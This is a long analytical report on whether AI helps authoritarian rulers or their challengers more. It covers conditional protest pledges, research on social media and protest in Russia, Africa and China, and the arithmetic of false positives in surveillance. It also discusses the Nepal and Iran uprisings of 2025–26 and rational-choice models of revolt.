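A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if enough other people make the same promise, as in "I will strike if 10,000 others do". It addresses the fear of acting alone.

Suppose 32,000 people in a city are willing to march, but each will stay home if the crowd, including them, would be smaller than some personal minimum.

| Smallest crowd they would join | People with this minimum | Running total |
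|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 6,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 32,000 |

Left to themselves, they all stay at home because nobody is willing to go first. With conditional pledges, an organizer first proposes a time, place and deadline. Each person then pledges to march if turnout reaches their minimum, without seeing anyone else's pledge. At the deadline, the system finds the largest group in which everyone's minimum is met. It drops the people who want 40,000, because even all 32,000 are too few for them. The remaining 12,000 are enough for everyone left, so the system tells them that the march is on. If no group had been large enough, the system would have cancelled the pledges and nobody would have marched.

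In Granovetter's terms, several crowd sizes satisfy F(r) = r, meaning that the share of people willing to join a crowd of that size equals the share already in it. A crowd that has to grow from nothing stops at the smallest of these sizes, which here is zero, but a pledge system can go straight to the largest. The announcement also helps create common knowledge, because each of the 12,000 learns the number and knows that the others have learned it.

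A simple website could do this counting. AI would matter more when people have complicated conditions for taking part. One person might march only in daylight, another only if the bus drivers strike too, and a third only if at least 50 people from her district come. A system that can discuss these conditions with thousands of people could search for the plan that would bring out the most people.

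The system's weakness is that people can break their pledges. If everyone expects 30 percent of pledgers to stay at home, 12,000 pledges mean a crowd of 8,400. People who will march only in a crowd of at least 10,000 then drop out. The remaining 8,000 pledges mean 5,600 marchers, so those who require 6,000 drop out too. That leaves 3,000 pledges and an expected crowd of 2,100. The expected 30 percent no-show rate has cut the march by more than 80 percent. The system could hold donations to a strike fund until the deadline and return them if too few people gave, but it can't enforce a promise to march.

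Conditional pledges do not end free riding. Someone who wants the government gone but would rather let others take the risk can decline to pledge. The pledges help people who are willing to act but afraid to act alone, and there may be many of them in a country where people are frightened.

Peixoto, a visiting professor at the University of Southampton, proposes something similar for campaigns in democracies. A shared ledger would record calls, donations and hours of canvassing, and set targets such as 200 more calls by midnight to pay for another organizer. People would contribute because they could see others contributing. Peixoto calls the idea speculative and says no such system exists at scale.

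### Keeping the list from the police

A list of pledgers would show the police each person's name and how large a crowd that person needs before acting, which is close to the hidden switching point in Kuran's theory. The police could arrest the 3,000 people willing to join the smallest crowds, leaving the rest with nobody to follow. They could also submit thousands of false pledges to trigger a march, so that the real pledgers ended up in a small crowd surrounded by officers. Checking identities would prevent this but would make it more dangerous to be on the list.

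One proposed answer is a confidential AI intermediary. It would receive the pledges, check that each came from a real person, announce the total if it was high enough, and delete everything else. The organizers would never see the names, so an infiltrator among them could not pass the names on.

Two kinds of technology might make such an intermediary trustworthy. Secure hardware keeps a computation hidden even from the owner of the machine that runs it. Newer forms of cryptography make it possible to compute with encrypted data, or to prove that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. A system could then prove that it held 12,000 valid pledges without showing whose they were. According to *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from the British government agency ARIA, secure hardware is practical now but offers weaker guarantees, while the cryptography is still impractical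 for many uses. ARIA is funding the programme with nearly £50 million. The programme aims to let AI agents negotiate and make checkable commitments for their users, and one of its goals is a way to prove that a system has deleted what it learned.

Counting pledges is a simple calculation, so it should be among the first things such methods can protect. Interviewing thousands of people about their conditions is much harder to do under encryption. Even with a perfect intermediary, the police could seize a phone with the pledge still on it, see from network records who had contacted the system, or block the system altogether.

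A tool can still be worth using when the authorities are listening. In the early 1960s, civil rights activists in the American South had to make long-distance calls through white operators, who often refused or monitored them. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee paid for special lines that bypassed the operators. Peixoto recounts that organizers knew the lines were probably tapped but used them to report violence and coordinate a response. The choice was easier in a country where publicity could bring some protection than it would be under most dictatorships.

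Confidential coordination would help the public, but companies could also use it to fix prices, and military officers could use it to plan a coup. A secret intermediary would work at least as well for a few dozen officers as for a million citizens.

### What earlier technology did

Social media and mobile phones have made it much easier for people to communicate, so their effects are some guide to what AI might do. But these effects are hard to separate from the characteristics of the places that adopt the technology early. A city with many young, educated people may have more users and more protests without one causing the other.

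Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, found a way around this problem in Russia. Fraud in the parliamentary elections of December 2011 set off an unexpected wave of protests, and on the first weekend people protested in 133 of the 625 cities in the study. The country's most popular social network was VK, which Pavel Durov launched in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He first invited students there to join, and they brought in friends and relatives from their home cities. Cities that happened to send more students to the university when Durov studied there therefore still had more VK users in 2011. Sending more students several years earlier or later made no such difference.

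The researchers used this accident to estimate the effect of VK itself. A 10 percent increase in a city's VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent. Since about 21 percent of the cities had a protest, 4.6 points is a large effect. These figures are from 2020 and may not be exact, because Enikolopov and colleagues corrected an error in two control variables in 2023. The researchers also found that VK use in 2011 did not predict protests from before VK existed, including those of the last Soviet years.

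VK seems to have increased protest mainly by helping people who were already angry to act together, rather than by turning people against the government. In cities with more users, the ruling party and its candidates won more votes, and weeks before the election people were less likely to say they were ready to protest. The effect on protest grew with city size and appeared only once VK had passed a certain share of the population. It was also weaker in large cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both.

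This supports the view that AI helps challengers, because a tool that only makes coordination easier can still put more people on the streets. But the split between VK and Facebook suggests that much of the benefit may disappear if a movement's members use AI systems that cannot work with one another.

In Africa, however, phones helped people mobilize only during economic downturns, when they had more to complain about and less to lose by taking time off to protest. Manacorda and Tesei (2020) found this in *Liberation Technology*, which compared mobile coverage with protests across the continent from 1998 to 2012. To check that phones were the cause, they used the fact that coverage spread more slowly in areas with frequent lightning, which damages equipment. The estimated effect was, if anything, larger with this method. By the same logic, cheap AI tools might matter a great deal in a crisis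 but would do little in a contented country.

The evidence from China is striking because the government censors social media so heavily. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu found in 2017 that places with more users of the microblogging site Weibo had more collective action, but did not claim that one caused the other. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), the same economists used 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 to measure how much people in different cities communicated, and compared this with protests and strikes from 2009 to 2017. They found that social media helped these events spread from city to city and from one cause to another. Hardly any of the posts gave explicit help with organizing, so learning that people elsewhere had acted seems to have been enough.

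None of these studies can show whether rulers or challengers gain more from the technology. They measure protests, and a government can survive many protests. They also cover years when rulers were still learning to use the technology against its users, and they concern tools that mainly carry messages between people. AI can also do the organizing work, so its effect on challengers could be larger, as could its effect on the police.

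### Nepal and the first uses of AI

The best recent example of fast organizing comes from Nepal. In early September 2025 the government ordered a block on 26 social media platforms, when young people were already angry about corruption and the wealth of politicians' children. Thousands marched in Kathmandu on 8 September, and police killed 19 people that day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day as protesters burned government buildings. Young activists then used Discord, a chat app popular with gamers, to debate who should lead an interim government. More than 100,000 people had joined their server, and Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won a poll there. She took office on 12 September, after talks between protesters' representatives, the army and the president.

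Strangers went from an uprising to agreeing on a candidate in about three days, which would have been very hard without a common place to talk. But Oli had resigned before the poll, so Discord did not bring him down. Anyone with an account could vote, including people outside the country, and the result counted because the army and the president accepted it. Young Moroccans also organized on Discord that autumn, but their government stayed in power.

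Discord is an ordinary chat service, and documented uses of AI by movements are more modest. Russian activists used AI to analyse video from polling stations in the 2018 presidential election. The software counted voters and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes, which helped the activists identify probable ballot stuffing. The government then stopped releasing election footage, according to a participant in the first Harvard workshop. Belarusians put forward a fake chatbot candidate to protest against limits on the opposition, and AI newsreaders reported on the repression in Venezuela in 2024. These projects exposed fraud or spread news at lower risk to people, but they did not organize crowds.

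Movements have been slow to go further. In *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, Chenoweth attributes this more to not knowing what the tools can do than to a dislike of algorithms. By the second workshop, in December 2025, organizers were trying many more tools, but each group tended to keep what it learned to itself. Chenoweth and colleagues planned to test some promising tools rigorously in the autumn and winter of 2026. The case that AI helps challengers more therefore still rests mostly on older technology and on what AI could do in principle.

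### Fast crowds and weak organizations

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci raised the most serious objection in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), before today's language models existed. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and sound equipment. In the process they learned to make decisions together and trust one another, which they could draw on later. A protest organized on social media can grow just as large within days, but its members have not had that practice. When the government offers talks or changes tactics, they may have no accepted way to choose a negotiator or try something new.

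If Tufekci is right, AI could make the problem worse by taking over the logistics as well as the publicity. Chenoweth and colleagues suggest that relying on online activism may already have left movements "broad and brittle", and worry that people who never do routine work will not become skilled organizers. Peixoto fears tools that tell people when and where to act, because people may stop acting as soon as the prompts stop. The falling success rate of mass campaigns in the 2010s fits this worry, although it may have other causes.

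Defenders of AI can reply that it can also do work that fast movements neglect, such as keeping minutes, staying in touch with members between protests, and preparing a negotiator overnight. A small example is Peter Levine's Civic Helpdesk, which writes agendas and recruitment messages for grassroots groups. Less paperwork could give organizers more time to meet people. Peixoto would have the software point out opportunities but let members choose the tactics, so that they still learn from making the choice.

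That reply is more convincing about tasks than about trust. AI could have written the Leipzig congregation's leaflets in a minute, but it could not have replaced the trust built during the seven years of peace prayers before the marches began.

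## The case that AI control undermines itself

Both arguments so far rest on the assumption that AI surveillance works. A third group of scholars doubts this, arguing that software for finding opponents will flag many harmless people, miss some real opponents, and depend on data from citizens and officials who have good reason to mislead the ruler. Relying on such software could leave the ruler with angrier subjects and a worse idea of what they think.

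The fullest version of this argument is *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an April 2026 essay by Jason Anastasopoulos, who teaches public administration at the University of Georgia, and Jie Lian of Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab. They accept that AI can identify people the police already suspect. In Moscow, for example, the metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after a one-man demonstration in 2019. But they dispute the stronger claim that a ruler can scan a whole population and stop opponents before they act.

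### Choosing a cut-off

Software of this kind gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score makes a person a suspect. A low cut-off flags many harmless people as threats (false positives), while a high one misses more real threats (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

Suppose a system scores a million people on how suspicious they look, and 100 of them are organizing against the government. With a cut-off of 60, it flags 95 of the organizers and 30,000 harmless people. With a cut-off of 90, it flags only 500 harmless people, but also only 40 organizers. Better software reduces these errors, but as long as some harmless people score higher than some organizers, no cut-off can eliminate both kinds.

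Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call threshold whiplash. Local officials in China have to prevent protests in their districts, so they prefer to flag too many people. When the public gets angry, Beijing steps in and loosens the rules until the next sensitive moment.

Since March 2022, large Chinese platforms have had to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilize people, and update the filing when the system changes. The essay treats this as a sign of how much effort the state puts into calibration. But the rule covers what platforms show users, and the essay offers little direct evidence about the cut-offs in police software.

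### Ten thousand false alarms

Because organizers are rare, even a small error rate produces far more false suspects than real ones. In the same population of a million people with 100 organizers, a system that flags 99 percent of organizers and clears 99 percent of everyone else would catch 99 organizers. It would also flag 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless people, which is 9,999. The police would then have 10,098 names, and fewer than one in a hundred would belong to an organizer.

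In general, the share of flags that are correct is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

where p is the proportion of organizers in the population and a is the accuracy. Anastasopoulos and Lian give a similar example, with ten threats in a million people, and conclude that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." More computing power cannot change the formula, but it may well raise a, and the results are very sensitive to a.

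| Accuracy both ways | Organizers caught | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | about 100 | 50% |
| 99.999% | about 100 | about 10 | 91% |

Half the flags are correct once the error rate falls to one in ten thousand, the proportion of organizers in the population. A police force could easily investigate the 200 people flagged, so the claim is too strong on arithmetic grounds.

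Whether any system can be that accurate depends on the task. Matching a face to a photograph on file has a right answer, and more data and computing power make it easier to find. Predicting who will organize a protest is much harder. The police have few confirmed organizers to learn from, and some of the people who matter most don't yet know what they will do, like the person in Granovetter's square with a threshold of 1, who joins only because someone else has broken a window.

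A ruler would also struggle to find out how accurate the system was. If the system flags someone, the police question them, and they never protest, the flag may have been a mistake or the questioning may have deterred them. The records would look the same either way, and the company that sold the software would prefer to count it as a success.

### Checking the list

The police can run a second test on the people on the first list instead of arresting them all. If that test is also 99 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag 98 of the 99 organizers and only 100 of the 9,999 harmless people. Together, the two tests flag about as few harmless people as a single test with 99.99 percent accuracy would, though they miss one more organizer than the first test alone.

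People can do this second check, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that it creates a bottleneck. At half an hour per name, 10,098 names take about 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 126 officers. A country of 90 million would need more than 11,000 officers for the same job. According to Nathan Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), China's censors already divide the work this way. Software makes the first pass, and people judge the doubtful cases and adjust the system's sensitivity. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, takes some comfort from how much human labour this still requires.

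That comfort may not last, because a language model could now read each suspect's messages closely and cheaply. But two systems reading the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes. Both might flag a student who jokes about overthrowing the government, for example. If a tenth of the harmless people on the first list would be wrongly flagged by any second check of this kind, about 1,090 of them remain instead of 100, and only one flag in twelve is correct. A second check helps most when it uses different evidence, such as an informant's report.

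The police can also test a smaller group. Suppose 60 of the 100 organizers are among 5,000 known contacts of earlier activists. If the police apply the original 99 percent test only to those 5,000, it flags about 59 organizers and 49 harmless people. It misses the 40 organizers outside the group, but most secret police forces would find a list useful if more than half the people on it were organizers. The example of a million strangers therefore makes the ruler's task look harder than it often is, although it does describe the problem of catching newcomers nobody suspects.

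### A ruler who doesn't mind

Some rulers may not care how many harmless people they flag. A text-message warning costs almost nothing, so they lose little by sending ten thousand unnecessary ones. Much harsher measures may also carry little political risk if they fall on a minority with few allies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites several Human Rights Watch reports on the use of big data against Muslims in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities detained people on an enormous scale.

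False positives also weaken deterrence less than their number suggests. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false positives teach citizens that obedience doesn't keep them safe. But under the 99 percent test, a harmless person has a 1 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 99 percent for an organizer. Staying out of politics is still much safer, even though almost everyone flagged is innocent.

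People see who gets arrested, not those probabilities, and if the police act on the whole list, about 99 in every 100 arrests will look senseless. The errors may also add up. If the police scan everyone each month and the mistakes fall on different people each time, more than 11 percent of harmless people will be flagged within a year. They and their families will then share a grievance with thousands of strangers. This lowers one of the challengers' coordination costs, since it gives people who had nothing in common something to protest about.

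False positives are therefore most dangerous to a ruler when the punishment is serious and falls on people from every part of society. A ruler who only issues warnings, or who targets an isolated group, can tolerate many false positives.

### The dictator's information problem

The more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell whether their support is real, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. Farrell (2023) describes the resulting trade-off in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Rulers want to stop people from expressing discontent in public, because others might rally around it, but they also want to know how much discontent there is. Some run secret opinion polls or set up petition systems to learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

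Software that infers hidden opinions has to learn from data. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression removes useful information from the data, so AI works worse where there is more repression. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem.

To test the idea, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo and scored them for political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had used. Censorship software became less accurate as repression increased, and the loss was greatest in political crises, when people start to say what they think. Farrell explains that adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped because they had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. Open societies thus supply examples of the dissent that censors have silenced at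 home.

Law is more doubtful that foreign data can fill the gaps, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad. Yang's result suggests that foreign data still helps. It also suggests that the problem has shrunk since the experiment, because today's language models are trained on huge amounts of uncensored text and can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context. But these models have biases of their own. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, found that government control of the media affects these models' answers, because state media end up in their training data. If a ruler asked such a model how popular he was, his own propaganda might influence the answer.

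Recognizing a forbidden message is also easier than knowing how many people agree with it. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that when a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a private joke about immortality, the colleague never received it. The filter blocked the joke, but people who know it covers private messages will be more careful about what they say in private too. The government then has to rely more on their purchases and movements, which are much harder to interpret than an honest opinion.

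Officials also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials report fewer incidents when leaders ask for stability and more threats when leaders ask for vigilance. Putting these reports through a model makes them look more objective than they are.

Citizens also change their behaviour once they know what the system detects. They wear masks, leave their phones at home, or use new slang, and a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes less useful. Anastasopoulos and Lian count this as a weakness of surveillance, but evasion can also make it harder for challengers to organize, even when the surveillance catches hardly anyone. Someone without a phone can't hear that the meeting place has changed, and slang that the police don't understand may also confuse potential allies.

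### China's health codes and the White Paper protests

China's "zero-covid" policy is the essay's main example of whiplash. The Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red code on their phone, which could determine whether they could travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people's codes turned red by mistake, and they went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly gave red codes to people with money in rural banks caught up in a corruption scandal, to stop them from travelling to protest.

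That October, banners attacking the lockdowns and the "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. In November, people protested in several cities, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. A blank sheet contains no forbidden words for a filter to detect, but everyone in the street knew what it meant, whereas a secret code is usually understood by only a few people. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of covid rules since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests.

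These events show that extensive surveillance does not rule out nationwide protest. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, make the same point and add that China's system of control also relies on human intermediaries. But the Health Code is weak evidence about calibration. It was an epidemic-control tool, and most people were angry about the lockdowns, which they would have hated even if the codes had been perfectly accurate. The economy was also suffering, which gave the government another reason to change course. The red codes in Henan are better evidence of the delegation problem than of statistical error, because the software did what local officials wanted, and this local abuse damaged trust in a national system.

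People who think AI favours rulers can point out that the party stayed in power and punished some of the protesters afterwards. The protests are also consistent with the study by Beraja and colleagues, because police AI only weakened the response to conditions that favour unrest, and in 2022 almost the whole country had the same grievance at once.

### Iran, January 2026

Iran had been expanding its surveillance for years before the protests of January 2026. After the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests of 2022, it installed AI-enabled cameras at major junctions, partly to catch women who did not cover their hair. The Stimson Center describes how police could combine the footage with phone data and card-reader records, and how an app called Nazer let citizens report the number plates of cars carrying unveiled women. Many women kept defying the rules. Forbidden Stories interviewed Iranians who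 hid their faces behind masks and scarves while they sabotaged the cameras.

Protests over economic hardship began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. They peaked on 8 January, according to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran*. That day the authorities shut down almost all telecommunications, including much of the domestic network. The UN's special rapporteur on human rights in Iran reports that the shutdown lasted about three weeks and seriously disrupted the protesters' coordination (Sato (2026), *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran in 2025*). Security forces had used lethal force from the start, but they used far more from 8 January. Witness accounts and videos show them firing from rooftops into unarmed crowds and using vehicle-mounted machine guns.

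Nobody knows how many people they killed. The government reported 3,117 deaths and blamed most on "terrorists". At about the same time, Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) documented at least 3,428 killings and warned that the real number was much higher. By 15 February the news agency HRANA had confirmed 7,015 deaths, including at least 6,508 protesters and 214 members of the security forces, and was reviewing 11,744 more. Sato calls this estimate conservative and reports that doctors and families give figures in the tens of thousands. Seven thousand is therefore a reasonable minimum, and the true number may be several times higher.

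Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence, including by foreign militias, and not through technology. The cameras did not keep people at home or give the government enough warning to stop the protests early. Cutting off the network also hurt the economy, and small firms that sold online lost up to 80 or 90 percent of their revenue. The shutdown must also have deprived the police of many of the messages and posts that surveillance software reads. The Iranian regime found enough people willing to shoot, but *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian's follow-up essay of October 2026, argues that even rulers who can see everything need people to carry out their orders, and that those people may shirk or defect.

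The shutdown also counts against the view that AI helps challengers more than rulers. Tools for organizing are of little use when a government can switch off the network they run on and is willing to accept the losses. Only a few Iranians could get videos out through Starlink satellite equipment, which is illegal there.

Those who think AI favours rulers can reply that surveillance helped the government find protesters afterwards. According to CircleID, some protesters received text messages saying that the authorities had recorded their presence at illegal gatherings, and the government used phone locations and facial recognition to list suspects. An organizer with a group that monitors detentions told CBS News that officials were going through footage from street cameras, shops and drones to trace people to their homes and workplaces. Hafezi (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Iran rounds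 up thousands in mass arrest campaign after crushing unrest*, that plainclothes forces had arrested thousands by the end of January. According to a rights group cited in *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (Rad, 2026), courts had sentenced at least 121 people to death over the protests by November.

Software that cannot predict who will protest may thus still help to punish those who did. False positives make up a much smaller share of the flags in this kind of search. If 10,000 people in a city of a million took part, a system that correctly classifies 99 percent of participants and 99 percent of non-participants flags 9,900 of each, so half its flags are correct instead of one in a hundred.

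It is much less clear whether these arrests will deter the next uprising. Students protested again in February, and another wave of protests began in November. But by then Israeli and American air strikes had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the war had changed so much else that the later protests are a poor test of what surveillance can do.

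## Whether surveillance makes joining an uprising too risky

The arrests that followed Iran's protests will deter the next uprising only if people weigh their own risk heavily when deciding whether to join. The economist Gordon Tullock thought they gave it far more weight than the cause. *The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) applies Olson's reasoning to revolts. One citizen can hardly affect whether a better government arrives, but he can affect whether he ends up with a medal or a prison sentence.

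### What one person gains by joining

*Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) gives a simple version of the argument. V is what a new government is worth to one person, and C is that person's expected cost of taking part.

| How the uprising is going | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| It will win easily | V − C | V |
| One more person will decide it | V − C | 0 |
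| It will lose easily | −C | 0 |

A person who joins bears C in every row but brings about the new government only in the middle row. The net gain from joining is therefore d × V − C, where d is the chance that one person's joining decides the outcome. In a country of millions, d is tiny, so hardly anyone should join.

Tullock added private motives to the sum. Some rebels hope for a reward if they win, and some enjoy taking part, though Tullock thought people would take risks "for the fun of it, but not very severe ones". Morris Silver later widened enjoyment to include a sense of duty and a taste for adventure. With these motives, the net gain from joining is

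d × V + s × W + E − (1 − s) × i × L

where s is the chance that the uprising succeeds, W is a private reward after victory, E is what taking part is worth whatever the outcome, i is the chance that the police identify the person, and L is the loss from punishment. The term (1 − s) is there because a government that has fallen can't punish anyone, as Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, points out.

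A nurse might value a new government at 100,000. Her chance of deciding the outcome is one in a million, so the prospect of a new government adds 0.1 to her expected payoff from joining. She expects no reward after victory, but marching with her neighbours is worth 600 to her. She values avoiding punishment at 10,000 and thinks the uprising has a 20 percent chance of success.

If the police identify 2 percent of marchers, her expected punishment is 0.8 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 160. Marching still leaves her 440 better off, so she marches. If they identify 60 percent, her expected punishment is 4,800, and she stays home even though she wants the government gone just as much. She would stay home at any rate above 7.5 percent, so the police don't need a very good system to deter her.

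Better surveillance also makes her decision depend more on other people. At 2 percent, she would march even if she were sure the uprising would fail, because 200 is less than 600. At 60 percent, she would march only if she thought the uprising had at least a 90 percent chance of success.

The calculation assumes she counts only her own benefit from a new government. *Protest Puzzles* (Shadmehr 2021) drops that assumption and lets each citizen value a fraction of what everyone else would gain. If the nurse cares about each of a million other citizens 1 percent as much as about herself, their freedom is worth a billion to her, and a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it about is worth 1,000. In a larger country her chance of being decisive would be smaller, but more people would benefit, and the two effects cancel out.

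This makes mass revolts much less puzzling and the nurse slightly harder to deter. At 60 percent, though, she would still stay home unless she cared about strangers roughly four times as much.

### Which motives surveillance can reach

Lichbach (1994) sorted about two dozen solutions to the rebels' collective action problem into four families, and developed the scheme in *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995). Lichbach wrote long before AI surveillance, so the last column below is this report's application of the scheme.

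| Family | How it gets people to act | What AI surveillance does |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Changes one person's costs, rewards or chances | Raises the cost, but leaves rewards after victory alone |
| Community | Draws on shared beliefs | Leaves the beliefs alone, but can reveal who knows whom |
| Contract | Draws on mutual agreements | Can expose an agreement and everyone who made it |
| Hierarchy | Uses an organization with authority over its members | Makes leaders and members easier to find |

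The damage to organizations may matter most. In Samuel Popkin's account of Vietnam, which Courtois and colleagues review, the Viet Minh and several religious movements won peasants over by representing them against landlords in court or getting their rents reduced, and they helped only people who joined. An organization that works this way has to know who its members are, and police who can search its messages can identify them too.

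Somebody also has to build the organization before it can reward anyone. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox, because the founders face the free-rider problem with no rewards to share out. Surveillance makes their position worse, because they have no crowd to hide in and may spend months leaving records of whom they met.

Surveillance has much less effect on duty and anger. Days before Nicaragua's dictator Anastasio Somoza left the country in July 1979, the Sandinista leader Daniel Ortega still doubted that he would live to see victory. Someone with that doubt isn't fighting for a comfortable life afterward. In the nurse's position, a person who values marching at 2,400 would give up once the chance of identification passed 30 percent, and a person who values it at 6,000 would hold out until 75 percent. At 60 percent, then, the government faces a smaller crowd of people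 who are hard to frighten.

Even under surveillance, people can also still hope to be rewarded if the uprising wins. The nurse would march at 60 percent for a post worth a little over 21,000 to her, since she has a 20 percent chance of getting it. But few people can expect such posts, and most who can are already close to power. Tullock therefore thought that dictators had more to fear from their own officials than from crowds. Surveillance also makes these rewards less attractive, because it keeps some people from joining, and a smaller uprising is less likely to win.

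### Punishment after the crowd has gone home

A large crowd used to protect its members because the police could catch only so many people before everyone went home. If the police can identify people from recordings, they can keep catching participants for months afterward.

In this example, the police can either arrest 300 people on the night of a protest or wait, identify 60 percent of those who came, and punish up to 6,000 of them over the next year.

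| Size of crowd | Risk of arrest on the night | Risk of punishment later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Larger crowds still protect their members, but only once they are much larger than before. When the police had to act on the night, growth from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut each person's risk by nine tenths. Now the same growth doesn't reduce the risk, and this is when a movement most needs new people. If the punishment is easy to impose, such as dismissal from a state job, the police may be able to punish far more than 6,000 people, in which case even a crowd of 100,000 offers little protection.

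Besides cameras, Privacy International also describes IMSI catchers, which imitate a phone mast and can record which phones are nearby. Wearing a mask doesn't prevent this. Police can also threaten people without visiting them, as Iran's text messages to protesters show.

A ruler who waits to punish protesters deters only those who expect him to stay in power. A protester who thinks the government will fall within a week has little reason to fear a trial in six months. Delayed punishment therefore makes people care less about whether a crowd is too big to arrest and more about whether it is big enough to bring down the government.

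Apolte combines Tullock's reasoning with a threshold model, which makes it possible to estimate how far punishment moves the tipping point. Apolte considers a group of potential rebels, the most fearful of whom give the cost of punishment twice as much weight as the least fearful. If they protest only to express themselves, and the government would almost certainly survive without their revolt, the equations imply that disloyalty starts to feed on itself once people expect the disloyal share of the group to exceed

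√(1 − G/C)

where G is the satisfaction of protesting and C is the cost of punishment, here multiplied by the chance of identification. If G is 90 percent of C, the tipping point is about 32 percent of the group. Doubling the chance of identification doubles C and raises the tipping point to about 74 percent. The exact numbers depend on Apolte's assumptions about how fear varies, but they show how a moderate improvement in surveillance could put a cascade out of reach. This is consistent with the finding of Beraja and colleagues that police AI in China weakened the effect of conditions that favour unrest.

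A ruler who can single out opponents may also do less for everyone else. Xu Xu's 2021 study compared Chinese counties as they adopted digital surveillance systems at different times. Local governments with these systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell opponents from supporters has to keep the whole population reasonably content, and that surveillance lets him arrest the dangerous few instead. Tullock's calculation may explain why cutting public goods need not provoke an uprising. Worse schools and clinics make a new government more valuable to everyone, but they give each person little extra reason to rebel, because one person's participation is very unlikely to decide the outcome.

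### Whether other people's turnout attracts or deters

If large crowds attract more people, surveillance that keeps a few at home will also keep others away. But if people stay at home because they think enough others are going, some of them will come out when a few marchers drop out. Researchers have tested how people respond to expected turnout by telling them how many others planned to protest.

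The best-known experiment, *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019), studied Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march of 1 July. In 2016 the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to march and what share of the other survey participants they thought planned to. The day before the march, they told about two thirds of the students, chosen at random, that the true figure was 17 percent. Two weeks later they asked who had marched, and 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

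| First guess about others' plans | Learned the true figure? | Students who marched |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 10 of 288 |
| Below 17% | Yes | 8 of 585 |
| Above 17% | No | 1 of 113 |
| Above 17% | Yes | 18 of 248 |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people were going than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer were, so participation in this march was a strategic substitute. For each percentage point by which students raised their estimate of others' turnout, their own chance of marching fell by about 0.55 points.

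Only 37 of the students marched, so the estimate would have changed noticeably if a few students had decided differently. But the effect appeared separately in both groups, and it held when the researchers compared it with 10,000 random reshufflings of who had received the information.

Researchers also dispute what the students believed. Cantoni and colleagues paid them for guesses within two percentage points of the truth. Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, show that this rewards people for naming the figure they think most likely, while a decision to march should depend on the average of all the figures they think possible. Someone might think 14 percent the most likely turnout but see some chance of a huge one, which brings the average to 27 percent. On hearing 17 percent, that person would raise the guess but lower the average. If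 the person then stayed at home, the reason could be that the march now looked smaller. Canen and Chakraborty estimate that over a third of the students may have changed their guesses and their averages in opposite directions.

This objection is more convincing for the students who guessed too low. A student who thought 35 percent was the most likely turnout would normally have had an average estimate well above 17 percent too, so the news should have lowered both estimates. Turnout changed most among the students who had guessed too high, so the objection can't easily explain the whole result.

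An experiment on climate protest found an even larger effect. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) surveyed 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities around the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. On average, participants first guessed that 25 percent of the people in the survey would attend their local event, but only 11 percent did. Each additional percentage point of turnout a person expected cut their own chance of taking part by 0.67 percentage points.

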